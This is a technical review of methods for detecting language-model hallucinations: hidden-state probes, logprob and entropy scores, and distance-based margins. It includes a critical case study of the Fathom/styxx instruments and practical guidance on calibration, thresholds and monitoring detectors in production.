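These results bear on whether models have a general internal marker of truth. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. They counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, in case the signal had reversed, so no probe could score below 0.5. They also chose the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but these two choices make that weak evidence for a general marker.

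Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the score of a simpler measure, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, from the probes' scores. For Mistral 7B, the transferred probes rarely did better than the simpler measure. The exceptions were mostly between datasets that need similar skills. Probes transferred among three question sets that require recalling facts, and among three that require common sense. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth, although they couldn't explain why probes trained on trivia transferred to mathematics but not the reverse.

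There is also evidence that some directions transfer. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked on topics it hadn't seen, and Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred well from long answers to short ones. In Srey and colleagues' experiments, hidden-state probes kept an AUROC of about 0.80 on new datasets with the same response format. These results are compatible with skill-specific signals because most of the tests involve recalling facts. The AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64 on new formats could come from a weak general signal or from the output confidence that Orgad and colleagues subtracted.

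A probe trained on one dataset probably relies on some features common to many tasks and others specific to that dataset. Training on varied data should favour the common features, and Orgad and colleagues cite *Truth is Universal* as evidence that it can help. The claim of a general truth signal needs a stricter test. A probe trained on many tasks should beat a classifier trained on output probabilities when both are tested on a task that was in neither's training data.

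### Detection by kind of error

Performance on familiar data also varies with the kind of error. In this table, the output score is token entropy for the biographies and the lowest logit among the answer tokens for trivia and mathematics. Semantic entropy, which requires sampling several answers, scored 0.72 on the biographies, better than token entropy.

| Kind of error | Model | Probe AUROC | Output score AUROC |
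|---|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims in biographies | Qwen3 8B | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Wrong short answers to trivia questions | Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Wrong short answers to trivia questions | Llama 3 8B | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Contradiction of a supplied source, by task | Llama 2 7B | 0.64–0.69 | – |
| Mathematical errors | Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Mathematical errors | Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.89 |

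Invented entities are among the easier errors to detect in long answers, and Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.87 on them. Biography claims are a broader category, because a claim can be false even when every name in it is real. This may partly explain their lower score.

For short factual answers, the probe detects errors modestly better than the output score, and this advantage depends on locating the answer tokens. The errors both miss tend to be errors the model repeats.

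A text-only network can already do well at detecting contradictions of a supplied source by comparing the source with the model's output. Researchers should also test any such detector within each task because of the imbalance that Dubanowska and colleagues found.

The very high scores for mathematics come from a probe on the final answer, trained on the same dataset, so they don't show that the probe can find a faulty step. Results for logic are less consistent. On ProntoQA, the AUROC of uncertainty profiles ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 depending on the model, so a detector that works on arithmetic may be little better than chance on deduction.

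### Confident errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied errors that should be especially hard to catch from probabilities. They call these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". An answer has to pass three tests:

1. The model answers the plain question correctly six times out of six, the same test of knowledge as in the 2024 study of ignorance and error.
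2. It answers wrongly when the same question follows a different introduction.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

One introduction is a child's message asking for help with a school project, and the other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test that Bob only needs to pass. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. They chose the certainty threshold that gave the fewest errors when separating equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

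Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above that threshold. For Mistral 7B with the child's message, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% were above 0.9. Certainty on errors was at least as high for Gemma 2 27B as for the 9-billion-parameter version, so the problem didn't disappear with the larger model.

Whenever the certainty of right and wrong answers overlaps, some errors will fall above any sensible threshold. To check whether the confident errors were only noise, Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that produced them under the two introductions. They divided the number of questions in both sets by the number in either set. This overlap was 7% to 36%, depending on the model, dataset and certainty measure, compared with 2% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. The result rules out pure noise, but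 the cause could still be something simpler in the questions themselves, such as a popular wrong answer or a first token that the right and wrong answers share.

The Alice and Bob introduction also makes the word "despite" harder to interpret. Alice is described as the smarter student, but Bob answers, so a confident wrong answer could be a good prediction of what a weak student would write. The child's message is better evidence because it includes no weak student for the model to imitate.

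Methods that withhold uncertain answers missed a substantial share of the errors. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but it would also withhold correct answers, many of which had low certainty. Hidden states did better in Wang's experiment on confident answers about company filings, but Simhi and colleagues didn't test whether they would do better here.

### Distance from memorised answers

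*Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) argues that a model's hidden state converges to a particular region for each fact it has memorised. If the model never learned the answer, its hidden state should lie far from all such regions, even when it assigns high probability to its output.

They tested this with facts that no model could have met before. They invented 1,600 entities with names such as E000123, gave each a five-digit code, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B to memorise the codes using small adapters. For each entity $i$, they averaged the final-layer hidden states produced by several wordings of the question to get a centre, $m_i$. The "margin" of a new question with hidden state $h$ is the distance to the nearest centre:

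$$\delta = \min_i \lVert h - m_i \rVert$$

With centres at (0, 0) and (10, 0), a state at (1, 0) has a margin of 1, and one at (5, 12) has a margin of 13. Liang and colleagues measure the margin just before the first digit, so a detector using it could in principle stop a wrong code before the model writes it.

Correct answers about memorised entities had margins below 32 and invented codes for unfamiliar entities had margins above 104, so a threshold between the two catches every invented code without rejecting a correct answer. An entropy threshold that caught every invented code would also reject 99.5% of the correct answers, because about 13% of the invented codes had almost no entropy. This comparison exaggerates the margin's advantage because it depends on the most confident errors. Across 450 questions of several kinds, the AUROC was 0.993 for the margin and 0.968 for entropy.

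The synthetic task gives exact ground truth but makes detection unusually easy, because the detector has a stored centre for every entity in the training data. A list of the 1,600 names would separate familiar entities from unfamiliar ones just as well, without using hidden states. Fine-tuning also created the errors, because the original model correctly declined to give codes for unfamiliar entities.

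The results on ordinary facts are therefore more important. On 196 factual questions answered by the model without an adapter, the margin had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for entropy. Perfect separation on natural questions is surprising compared with other results in this field. The first things to check are whether any test questions were also used to define the centres, and whether a text classifier could tell the two groups of questions apart. On TruthfulQA, the margin had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.656 for entropy, and it did worse on adversarial reasoning questions.

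The margin is also weak at detecting errors when the prompt conflicts with a memorised fact. Liang and colleagues trained a model on one code, then gave it a different one in the prompt. The share of digits that matched the memorised code fell from about 77% at the first position to near chance at the fifth, while entropy stayed flat. The nearest centre belonged to the right entity in 96% of cases, so the distance to it gave little warning. No static measure reached an AUROC of 0.75. A reading at the first digit can't show that the model will go wrong several tokens later.

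They also predict that confident errors become a larger share of all errors as models grow. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average gap between the two highest logits on wrong answers. The share of wrong answers with entropy below 0.1 is then

$$C = e^{-c/\bar\Delta}$$

with $c$ about 5.9. This is the formula one would get if the gaps followed an exponential distribution and every gap above 5.9 counted as confident. An average gap of 5.9 gives a share of 37%, and doubling it gives 61%. The formula accounted for 88% of the variation across 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Confident errors rose from under 0.5% of all answers in models with less than a billion parameters to about 18% at 14 billion, the largest size tested. If the trend continues, entropy will miss more errors in larger models, but the experiment doesn't show how far it extends.

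Using the margin outside a controlled test would require centres for the facts that a model knows, and Liang and colleagues list computing these at scale as an open problem. What the regions represent is also unsettled. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) describe nearly the opposite picture, in which hallucinated answers collapse into a region. They found that right and wrong answers separated more clearly on simple factual questions, but often overlapped in summaries and on questions that invite misconceptions.

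## The Fathom and styxx instruments as a worked case

Fathom is research code for measuring "cognitive states" in language models, and styxx is a software package built on it. Alexander Rodabaugh's small group, Fathom Lab, publishes both and has filed three provisional US patents on the method. Once a developer installs styxx and changes one line of code, each model response comes with a category such as "reasoning" or "hallucination", a confidence score and a verdict of pass, warn or fail.

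The lab is worth studying because its old releases are still online, so anyone can compare its April 2026 claims with the corrections that followed. The lab tested its own instruments, and the November 2026 release of *styxx* lists no reruns by outsiders.

### A statistic for commitment

Fathom's main measure, "commitment intensity", requires the model's weights. At each token $t$, the code measures how coherent a sparse autoencoder's features are in late layers and subtracts their coherence in early layers. The statistic divides the largest difference by the number of spikes, $K_\tau$, above a threshold $\tau$:

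$$C_\Delta(t) = C_{\text{late}}(t) - C_{\text{early}}(t), \qquad S = \frac{\max_t C_\Delta(t)}{K_\tau}$$

If the largest difference is 0.9, $S$ is 0.9 with one spike and 0.3 with three. The lab interprets a high value as a few intense moments of commitment and a low value as exploration. Shuffling the tokens changes neither the maximum nor the count, so token order affects $S$ only by determining which tokens are included.

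The lab also describes $S$ as the maximum multiplied by an inverse participation ratio, a quantity from condensed-matter physics. If each of $K$ events has an equal share $1/K$, that ratio is $K \times (1/K)^2 = 1/K$, so multiplying by it is the same as dividing by $K$, and the reference to physics adds no evidence.

| Model | Layers | Tokens used | AUROC of $S$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | First 7 | 0.663 | 0.013 |
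| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | First 20 | 0.641 | 0.005 |

The token window differs between the models. The lab says this is because models with fewer layers need more tokens to settle, but two models are too few to test this. The $p$-values are valid only if the lab fixed the windows in advance. If it had tried ten independent windows on Gemma and kept the best, a useless statistic would reach $p = 0.013$ about 12% of the time. The preregistrations in the repository may show whether the lab fixed these windows beforehand.

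The lab also reports a combined $p$-value of 0.00018 by Fisher's method, but applying that method to the table's values of 0.013 and 0.005 gives 0.0007. The lab probably halved both values first, as in a one-sided test, because that gives about 0.0002.

On Gemma, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.607, and the lab writes in its summary that $S$ beats it, with "$p = 0.013$" alongside. That $p$-value compares $S$ with chance. Entropy's own $p$-value was 0.053, but having one $p$-value below 0.05 and the other just above it doesn't establish a difference between the measures. The listed figures imply standard errors of about 0.066 for $S$ and 0.055 for entropy. Since the lab reports almost no correlation between the two signals, the standard error of their difference is about 0.09. The observed difference is 0.056, and chance would produce one at least that large about half the time.

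The low correlation is a better argument for $S$, because two weak signals can be useful together. The lab reports that 65% of answers were hallucinated when commitment and entropy were both high, and 22% when both were low. To show that $S$ helps, the lab would need to set the cut-offs on one group of questions, test them on another and compare the result with entropy alone.

An earlier disclosure, *Fathom Monitor* (2026), tested $C_\Delta$ without the division. On TruthfulQA with Gemma 2 2B, it reports a difference of 0.407 standard deviations between the groups, with $p = 0.040$ and $n = 50$. These figures are consistent if $n$ is the number of answers in each group. If it is the total, an ordinary two-sided comparison would give a $p$-value of at least 0.16. The disclosure also tested $K$, or "depth", and found no relationship with hallucination ($p = 0.931$). The lab had therefore tried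 other statistics on this model before it published $S$, which is another reason to test $S$ on new questions.

Fathom Lab also claims that sparse autoencoders do "irreplaceable work", because three measures computed from raw activations found nothing. Those measures were specific summaries of the activations, such as the cosine similarity between layers, so an ordinary trained probe might still find a signal. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* compares an autoencoder with such a probe on a different task, separating entities that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model knew from ones it didn't. The best single autoencoder feature had an AUROC of 0.814, and a logistic regression on the hidden state had 0.887. Vicentino reports the two as statistically indistinguishable, so the autoencoder wasn't necessary for that task.

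### Six categories from the first 25 tokens

For closed models, where $S$ is unavailable, the package classifies the logprob trajectory by comparing the probabilities at the start of a response with stored averages for six categories: reasoning, retrieval, refusal, creative, adversarial and hallucination. The April 2026 release of *styxx* gives these accuracies from tests that left out one of 12 open models at a time. Random guessing would score 0.167.

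| Tokens used | Category | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Adversarial | 0.52 |
| First token | Reasoning | 0.43 |
| First 25 tokens | Reasoning | 0.69 |
| First 25 tokens | Hallucination | 0.52 |

The trajectories probably carry some information about the categories, but the table covers only four of the 12 combinations of six categories and two windows. It also omits the false-alarm rates that a user needs to interpret the accuracies. If 0.69 is the share of reasoning examples that the classifier labelled correctly, a classifier that labelled 69% of all responses "reasoning" at random would get about the same score.

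The probabilities at the first token depend only on the prompt, so the score of 0.52 for "adversarial" at that token measures how well the classifier recognises a type of prompt.

Below these accuracies, the lab lists "6/6 model families" and a preregistered $p$-value of 0.0315. Fathom's research page links that $p$-value to a different test, which checked whether a pattern found in some pairs of models also appears in another pair. The mean cosine similarity in that test was 0.769. The six "families" are two sizes of Llama 3.2, two sizes of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, so they come from only three developers. If the 12 models in the accuracy test are one pair from each of these families, leaving out one model still keeps the other model of its pair in the training data. Leaving out all of a developer's models would be a stricter test.

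Anthropic's API doesn't supply logprobs, so the package needs substitutes for them when it works with Claude. In the lab's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 84 examples, reported with version 6.2.1 of *styxx*, simple text rules chose the right category 53.6% of the time. The method that used a small companion model in Claude's place was right 45.2% of the time with Qwen 2.5 3B and 26.2% with Llama 3.2 1B. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the text rules' lead over Qwen is uncertain. Still, the text rules are a baseline that a probability-based classifier should beat on the same examples.

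The lab has better evidence for logprobs on narrower tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the smallest margin between the top two tokens anywhere in an answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.991, matching the result from sampling ten answers. The tasks included multiplication, where one uncertain digit can reveal a mistake. On smaller open models, the entropy of the first answer token had an AUROC of roughly 0.91 to 1.00 on arithmetic, code and logic, but only about 0.73 on factual questions.

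### Eight benchmarks and nine signals

The highest scores come from a different part of the package, the hallucination detector added in version 4.0 of *styxx*. Its test results cover eight benchmarks and are averaged over three random seeds, with $n = 150$ per dataset.

| Benchmark | AUROC |
|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 0.998 ± 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.994 ± 0.006 |
| HaluBench: RAGTruth | 0.807 ± 0.043 |
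| HaluBench: PubMedQA | 0.719 ± 0.051 |
| HaluEval-Dialog | 0.676 ± 0.037 |
| HaluEval-Summarization | 0.643 ± 0.060 |
| HaluBench: FinanceBench | 0.492 ± 0.026 |
| HaluBench: DROP | 0.424 ± 0.080 |

The same page says that the package works by following logprob trajectories, but these scores don't test that. The detector is a logistic regression on nine signals, which mostly compare the answer with a reference text. They cover named entities, whether the reference supports the answer, how much of the answer is new, and whether a separate language model finds a contradiction. The signals also include a probe, but the lab says the detector works on text from any model, including models that supply no logprobs, so it can't require the trajectory of the model that wrote the answer.

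The two near-perfect scores also come from benchmarks with prewritten answers. On HaluEval, the PARALLAX study's word-overlap control reached 0.98 without using a language model. TruthfulQA has no source documents, so the reference was probably one of its listed correct answers. If so, a true answer could match the reference almost word for word, which would make the task far easier than judging an answer without a reference. On RAGTruth, where language models made the errors during ordinary generation, the score was 0.807.

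In the lab's comparison on HaluEval, its detector scored 0.997, while HHEM, a 440-million-parameter classifier from Vectara, scored 0.764 on the same examples. However, the lab appears to have fitted its detector's nine weights to training examples from these benchmarks, while HHEM is a general-purpose classifier used as supplied. Part of the difference may therefore come from learning the style of HaluEval's false answers. A trained text-only baseline would show how large that part is.

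The lab attributes its failures on DROP and FinanceBench to the signals it chose, and this makes sense. DROP consists of questions about passages, and many of them require selecting the right phrase. Suppose that in one passage Smith kicks a 32-yard field goal and Jones kicks a 45-yard one, and the question is who kicked the longer one. "Smith" and "Jones" both appear in the passage, so a check for unfamiliar names can't distinguish them. Detecting that "Smith" is wrong requires comparing the distances.

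FinanceBench asks about company filings, and some answers need arithmetic. If revenue rose from 80 to 100, the correct growth rate is 25%. Both that figure and a wrong answer of 20% may be absent from the filing. A signal that gives new content a higher risk score would rate a wrong answer copied from the filing as safer than the correct one, so it could perform below chance.

It isn't clear that the detector fell below chance on DROP, though. If $n = 150$ means 75 right and 75 wrong answers, the earlier formula gives a standard error of 0.047, and 0.424 is 1.6 standard errors below 0.5. A useless detector would score at least that far from 0.5, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The lab elsewhere mentions a "300-pair" evaluation. With 150 answers of each kind, the difference would be 2.3 standard errors, which is stronger evidence of a below-chance score. But if ±0.080 is the standard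 deviation across the three seeds, the scores varied more than expected from either sample size, and an average over three such runs is compatible with 0.5 ($p \approx 0.24$). The cautious reading is that the detector has no usable signal on DROP, so reversing its output would be a mistake.

### What the lab withdrew or bounded

Over the following months, the lab retested many of its claims and published the failures. These are some of the larger corrections, from version 7.8.0 of *styxx* and the November release.

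| Earlier claim | What the lab later reported |
|---|---|
| A deception detector has an AUROC of 0.956 | 0.59 on TruthfulQA |
| An overconfidence detector has an AUROC of 0.770 | 0.571–0.604 on new responses, below a preregistered minimum of 0.70 |
| A probe for truth has an AUROC of 0.98 | The probe detects a surface artefact |
| One map carries a detector across all vendors' models | 0.617 in the worst case, below the minimum of 0.70 |
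| Models from different families share a geometry of concepts, with a similarity of 0.258 | Withdrawn because of a recording fault |
| A tool for checking summaries of code changes makes no false accusations | A panel upheld only 23 of 100 sampled accusations |

The deception detector shows how a probe can learn its labels rather than the property they are meant to mark. The lab told GPT-4o-mini to answer 100 questions honestly and then dishonestly, and trained a classifier on the wording of the 200 responses. Honest answers were longer, and word count alone accounted for most of the detector's performance. Word count was little help on TruthfulQA, where a false answer can be as long as a true one. The lab now says that its text-only instruments measure how text sounds, not whether it is true. The hallucination detector, still listed at 0.998 and 0.994, is one of these text-only instruments.

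The lab built nine detectors and found that a single feature dominated each one. It at first treated this as a discovery and announced that a general prediction had held in all nine cases. An erratum in June 2026 bounded or falsified the central claims of the paper behind that prediction. A simpler explanation for several of the detectors is that one obvious difference in wording may be enough to separate two groups of training texts produced by opposite instructions.

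Two of the lab's own experiments support this explanation. Adding one fixed string of flattering and emphatic words to new responses raised the sycophancy detector's score by an average of 0.938 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the lab matched true and false claims for wording, its text-only measure had an AUROC of 0.498, which is about chance. A method that compares each claim with repeated answers from the same model reached 0.966, but like semantic entropy, it would miss a mistake the model makes every time.

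The geometry error came from how the lab recorded the hidden states. The lab gave each model a list of words in eight prompt templates, one of which was just the word itself. The Qwen and Phi models add no start marker, so a one-token word occupied the first position, where those models produce an unusually large activation. In three of the six stored arrays, a single direction contained 95% to 99.7% of the variation between concepts. The similarity measure therefore reflected the effects of that activation as well as any shared organisation of concepts.

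The tool for checking code summaries doesn't use hidden states, but its failure was the most thoroughly measured. It had produced no false positives on two small collections, one of them the lab's own code history. The lab then set a minimum precision of 0.95 and ran the tool on 71,016 outside examples, but precision on the sample was 0.23.

### Reading other claims of this kind

To interpret a product's high reported score, a reader first needs to know which numbers went into the detector. The lab's software includes detectors based on logprobs, hidden states, repeated sampling and plain text, and a high score for one is not evidence that another works. A score that the detector could have produced from a saved transcript alone isn't evidence about the model's internal state.

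Old releases of this package still contain their old claims, and corrections to a description don't always extend to the code. The November release still contains the faulty geometry function because other files depend on an exact copy of it, and the corrected function is in a different location. Anyone citing a figure should check the latest release notes as well as the page where it first appeared.

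"Reproducible" can also mean several things. The lab's script recalculates 12 of its June figures from the stored arrays and matches all of them to three decimal places. That confirms the arithmetic but would not reveal a fault in the recordings. Finding such a fault requires rerunning the models and saving new hidden states, and checking whether the result generalises requires new prompts and models.

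The lab set minimum scores in advance and reported when its instruments missed them, which makes its negative results more believable, especially where they count against its own products. The positive results still come from this one group, which also wrote and scored the geometry correction on a single machine. The lab has published a script that lets outsiders check the fault at the first token on a small Qwen model, with a download of about one gigabyte.

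## Running a detector on live output

A detector that did well in testing can only run on live output if the application can record the inputs it needs. To record hidden states, the developer needs open weights or a model of their own. Logprobs used to be easier to get, but several recent commercial models don't supply them.

### Which models supply log-probabilities

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request logprobs only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the lack of logprobs as one of the changes introduced with Astra.

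Anthropic's API doesn't expose logprobs for Claude either, according to the documentation for *styxx*. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that the compatibility layer ignores requests for them and returns an empty field.

Google Cloud documents the parameters for requesting logprobs, but not every model accepts them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt reports getting logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models.

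| Model | Logprobs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, in a user's test |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, in the same test |

Where logprobs are available, the usual limit is 20 tokens per position. OpenAI's Java documentation, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, refers to the 20 most likely tokens, and LangChain gives a range of 1 to 20 for Gemini. The earlier results on truncation suggest that 20 is enough for most detectors.

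Turning reasoning off may also make the answers worse, so a developer may have to choose between a better answer and a measurable one. Alternatively, the developer can run the finished answer through an open observer model, as Rathmayr and colleagues did.

### How many flags are right

Suppose an application produces 1,000 answers, of which 5% are false. The detector catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the accurate ones. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 false answers and 95 of the 950 accurate ones, and the share of flags that are right is

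$$\frac{40}{40 + 95} = 30\%$$

Catching more errors hardly improves the share of flags that are right. If the detector caught all 50 false answers, only 34% of its flags would be right, because the 95 false alarms would remain. Cutting false alarms helps much more. If a stricter threshold caught only 25 of the false answers but wrongly flagged only 1% of the accurate ones, about 72% of the flags would be right.

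The 80% in this example is realistic for short answers but optimistic for long ones. With Llama-3.3-70B and the same 10% false-alarm rate, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe caught 86% of wrong trivia answers but only 65% of hallucinated entities in long factual responses. Token entropy caught 55% and 30%, respectively.

Long responses also trigger more false alarms, because each entity is another chance for one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, and its errors are independent. If a response contains 30 entities, all correct, the detector has a 96% chance of flagging at least one. Even if it wrongly flags only 1% of correct entities, the chance is 26%. A developer who wants one decision per response should therefore measure false alarms per response.

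### Calibration and thresholds

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are hallucinated. AUROC doesn't measure calibration. A probe can rank answers well and still give probabilities that are far too high, especially if hallucinations were more common in its training data than in live use.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sample from HaluBench, for example, is half hallucinated. If $\pi_0$ is the share of hallucinations in the training data and $\pi$ is the share in live use, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

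$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

With $\pi_0 = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.05$, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.17. For a logistic regression, the correction subtracts 2.94 from the constant $b$.

This formula assumes that only the share of hallucinations has changed. If live errors look different from training errors, the developer needs labelled live answers. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a logistic regression to these answers with the detector's original score as the only input, so it has two numbers to learn. The developer can then check the result by grouping new answers by score. Of 200 answers that score about 0.25, roughly 50 should be hallucinated.

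A calibrated score makes it possible to derive the threshold from costs. Let $C_M$ be the cost of missing a false answer and $C_F$ the cost of flagging an accurate one. Flagging is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. Applying that threshold to the uncorrected score would flag answers with a real risk as low as 0.6%.

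The detector in the first example prevents 40 misses and causes 95 false alarms. By the same reasoning, it is worth using only if a miss does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does after a flag. An unnecessary search wastes a few seconds, while withholding a correct answer may defeat the purpose of the application. It can therefore make sense to set a lower threshold for searching than for withholding.

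A threshold is also hard to test when false answers are rare. If 5% of answers are false, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 false ones, so a measured catch rate of 80% would have a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 91%.

### Running costs

Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured the extra time and memory that their detectors needed on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B:

| Detector | Extra time per response | Memory | AUROC |
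|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on logprob statistics | 2.1 ms | 11 MB | 0.615 |
| SAPLMA (one layer) | 111 ms | 635 MB | 0.751 |
| DRIFT-concat (several layers) | 541 ms | 2,539 MB | 0.737 |
| DRIFT (differences between layers) | 1,191 ms | 4,243 MB | 0.729 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Ten extra generations | – | 0.558 |

In this comparison, SAPLMA is both faster and more accurate than the probes that use more layers. The sampling method takes far more GPU time than any of them, about ten minutes per prompt for a model of this size, according to the paper.

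The probe times don't include the time needed to get the hidden states. The paper gives a separate figure of 9.6 ms per prompt for this, but that seems to be the 15.6 seconds it took to load the saved states divided by the 1,634 prompts, and it doesn't appear to include running the model. This matters little if the probe runs on the model that is writing the answer, since that model computes its hidden states anyway, but an observer model needs a full extra pass over the text.

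The probe times are also probably higher than they need to be. Once SAPLMA has its hidden state, computing the score takes 8,192 multiplications, and DRIFT's score takes 49,164. A modern processor can do either in well under a millisecond, so most of the measured time must be spent handling data.

### What breaks a detector

| Change | Typical sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Scores shift on a fixed set of prompts | Retest, and retrain any hidden-state probe |
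| Quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely) | The same text gets a different score, or the hidden states contain invalid values | Refit at the precision in use |
| New system prompt | Answer length, wording or the share of flags changes | Label new answers and recalibrate |
| New temperature | Answers vary more or less, and logprobs may change scale | Retest at the new setting |
| Numerical variation | Repeated runs give slightly different scores | Measure the spread and ignore smaller differences |
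| New kind of question | Flags cluster in one topic, or there is no visible sign | Label a sample from each topic |

A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI regularly changes the model behind the name "chat-latest", with updates in June, August and October 2026. In September, it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised developers to rerun evaluations that used them. Choosing a fixed version, where the provider offers one, prevents the model from being replaced but may not prevent changes like the September fix.

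Access to the signals can also disappear. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that two preview models began rejecting logprob requests that had worked until that day. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that they could get the chosen token's logprob from GPT-5.2, but that requesting two or more top tokens caused a server error. That error would have stopped a detector based on the margin between the top two tokens, but not one based on mean logprob.

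Anthropic's compatibility layer returns a normal response without logprobs, which is harder to notice than an error message. If the detector's code replaces the missing values with zero, it will treat every token as certain. The software should report "no reading" instead of a low risk.

Quantisation can cause obvious failures as well as small shifts. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu compressed Qwen3 32B to 4 bits, four of its layers produced invalid values on TruthfulQA, and they had to record the states again at 8 bits. Rathmayr and colleagues saw AUROC fall by up to 0.16 after a change of precision, which would be harder to spot because the probe still returned ordinary-looking scores.

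Temperature can change the logprobs if the software calculates them after applying it. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, they become 0.84 and 0.16, and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.43 nats. An alarm set at 0.5 nats would no longer go off, even though the model's logits were the same. A new system prompt can also change the kinds of error that occur, as a single added instruction did in Kim and colleagues' tests.

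Numerical results can vary between runs because computers round them, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many requests they process together. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, after which the two responses may diverge completely. Replaying a stored response keeps the text fixed, so small changes in score can be measured separately from this divergence.

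New kinds of question are the hardest change to detect without labels, because a detector that transfers poorly to them can still flag the usual share of answers but pick the wrong ones. Old results therefore need rerunning. *styxx* reports that Fathom Lab's tool for checking summaries of code changes once scored perfectly on a test using the lab's own code history. When the lab repeated the test on a longer version of that history, the tool raised four flags, all of them false.

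### A routine for checking and refitting

1. Save the model version, system prompt, temperature, numerical precision and score with every response.
2. Keep a fixed set of prompts and stored responses. Replay the responses after any software change, and generate new ones regularly to check for changes in the model.
3. Track missing readings, the share of answers flagged and the spread of scores, separately for each kind of question.
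4. Have people label random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers.
5. Recalibrate if the ranking is still good but the probabilities are off. Retrain if the AUROC has fallen.
6. Test the new detector alongside the old one, on labelled answers that played no part in the refit.

The unflagged sample in step 4 is needed to find false answers that the detector missed. Without it, the new probe would be retrained only on flagged answers, a distorted sample with no examples of those errors. The sample is easy to skip because checking it seems unproductive. In the first example, only ten of the 865 unflagged answers are false, so a reviewer who checks 200 would expect to find about two.

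### What to do with a flag

The simplest response to a high detector score is to withhold the answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by stopping Llama-3.3-70B whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, as they did for every other model tested.

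Selective answering therefore helps when wrong answers are harmful, but it doesn't help the model get more questions right. As described earlier, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. That may be acceptable when most answers are wrong. If only 5% of 1,000 answers were wrong, losing half of the correct ones would discard 475 good answers to avoid at most 50 bad ones.

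Looking up the flagged facts keeps more of the good answers. Obeso and colleagues' search-based labelling caught 81% of inserted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged entities. Suppose a search had the same error rates on whole answers, and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's. Here is what would happen to the 1,000 answers in the first example:

| Method | Searches | False answers caught | Accurate answers flagged | Flags that are right |
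|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 0 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Search only | 1,000 | 40 | 150 | 21% |
| Detector, then search | 135 | 32 | 15 | 68% |

The combination catches fewer errors than either method alone, but most of its flags are right and it needs far fewer searches. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since obscure facts are likely to be hard for both the probe and the search. Searching also helps little with mistakes in reasoning, which may need a calculation or a second attempt at the problem.

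A person can handle cases that a search can't settle, but reviewers may stop taking flags seriously if seven in ten are wrong. Showing reviewers the flagged passage and any evidence the search found, instead of only a score, helps. By default, Fathom Lab's tool now reports problems without blocking a code change. After the tool showed poor precision on outside examples, the lab switched off the kind of accusation that made up most of the sample. *styxx* reports that reviewers upheld only 16 of 100 accusations from a repaired version, and that the lab stopped trying to fix it.
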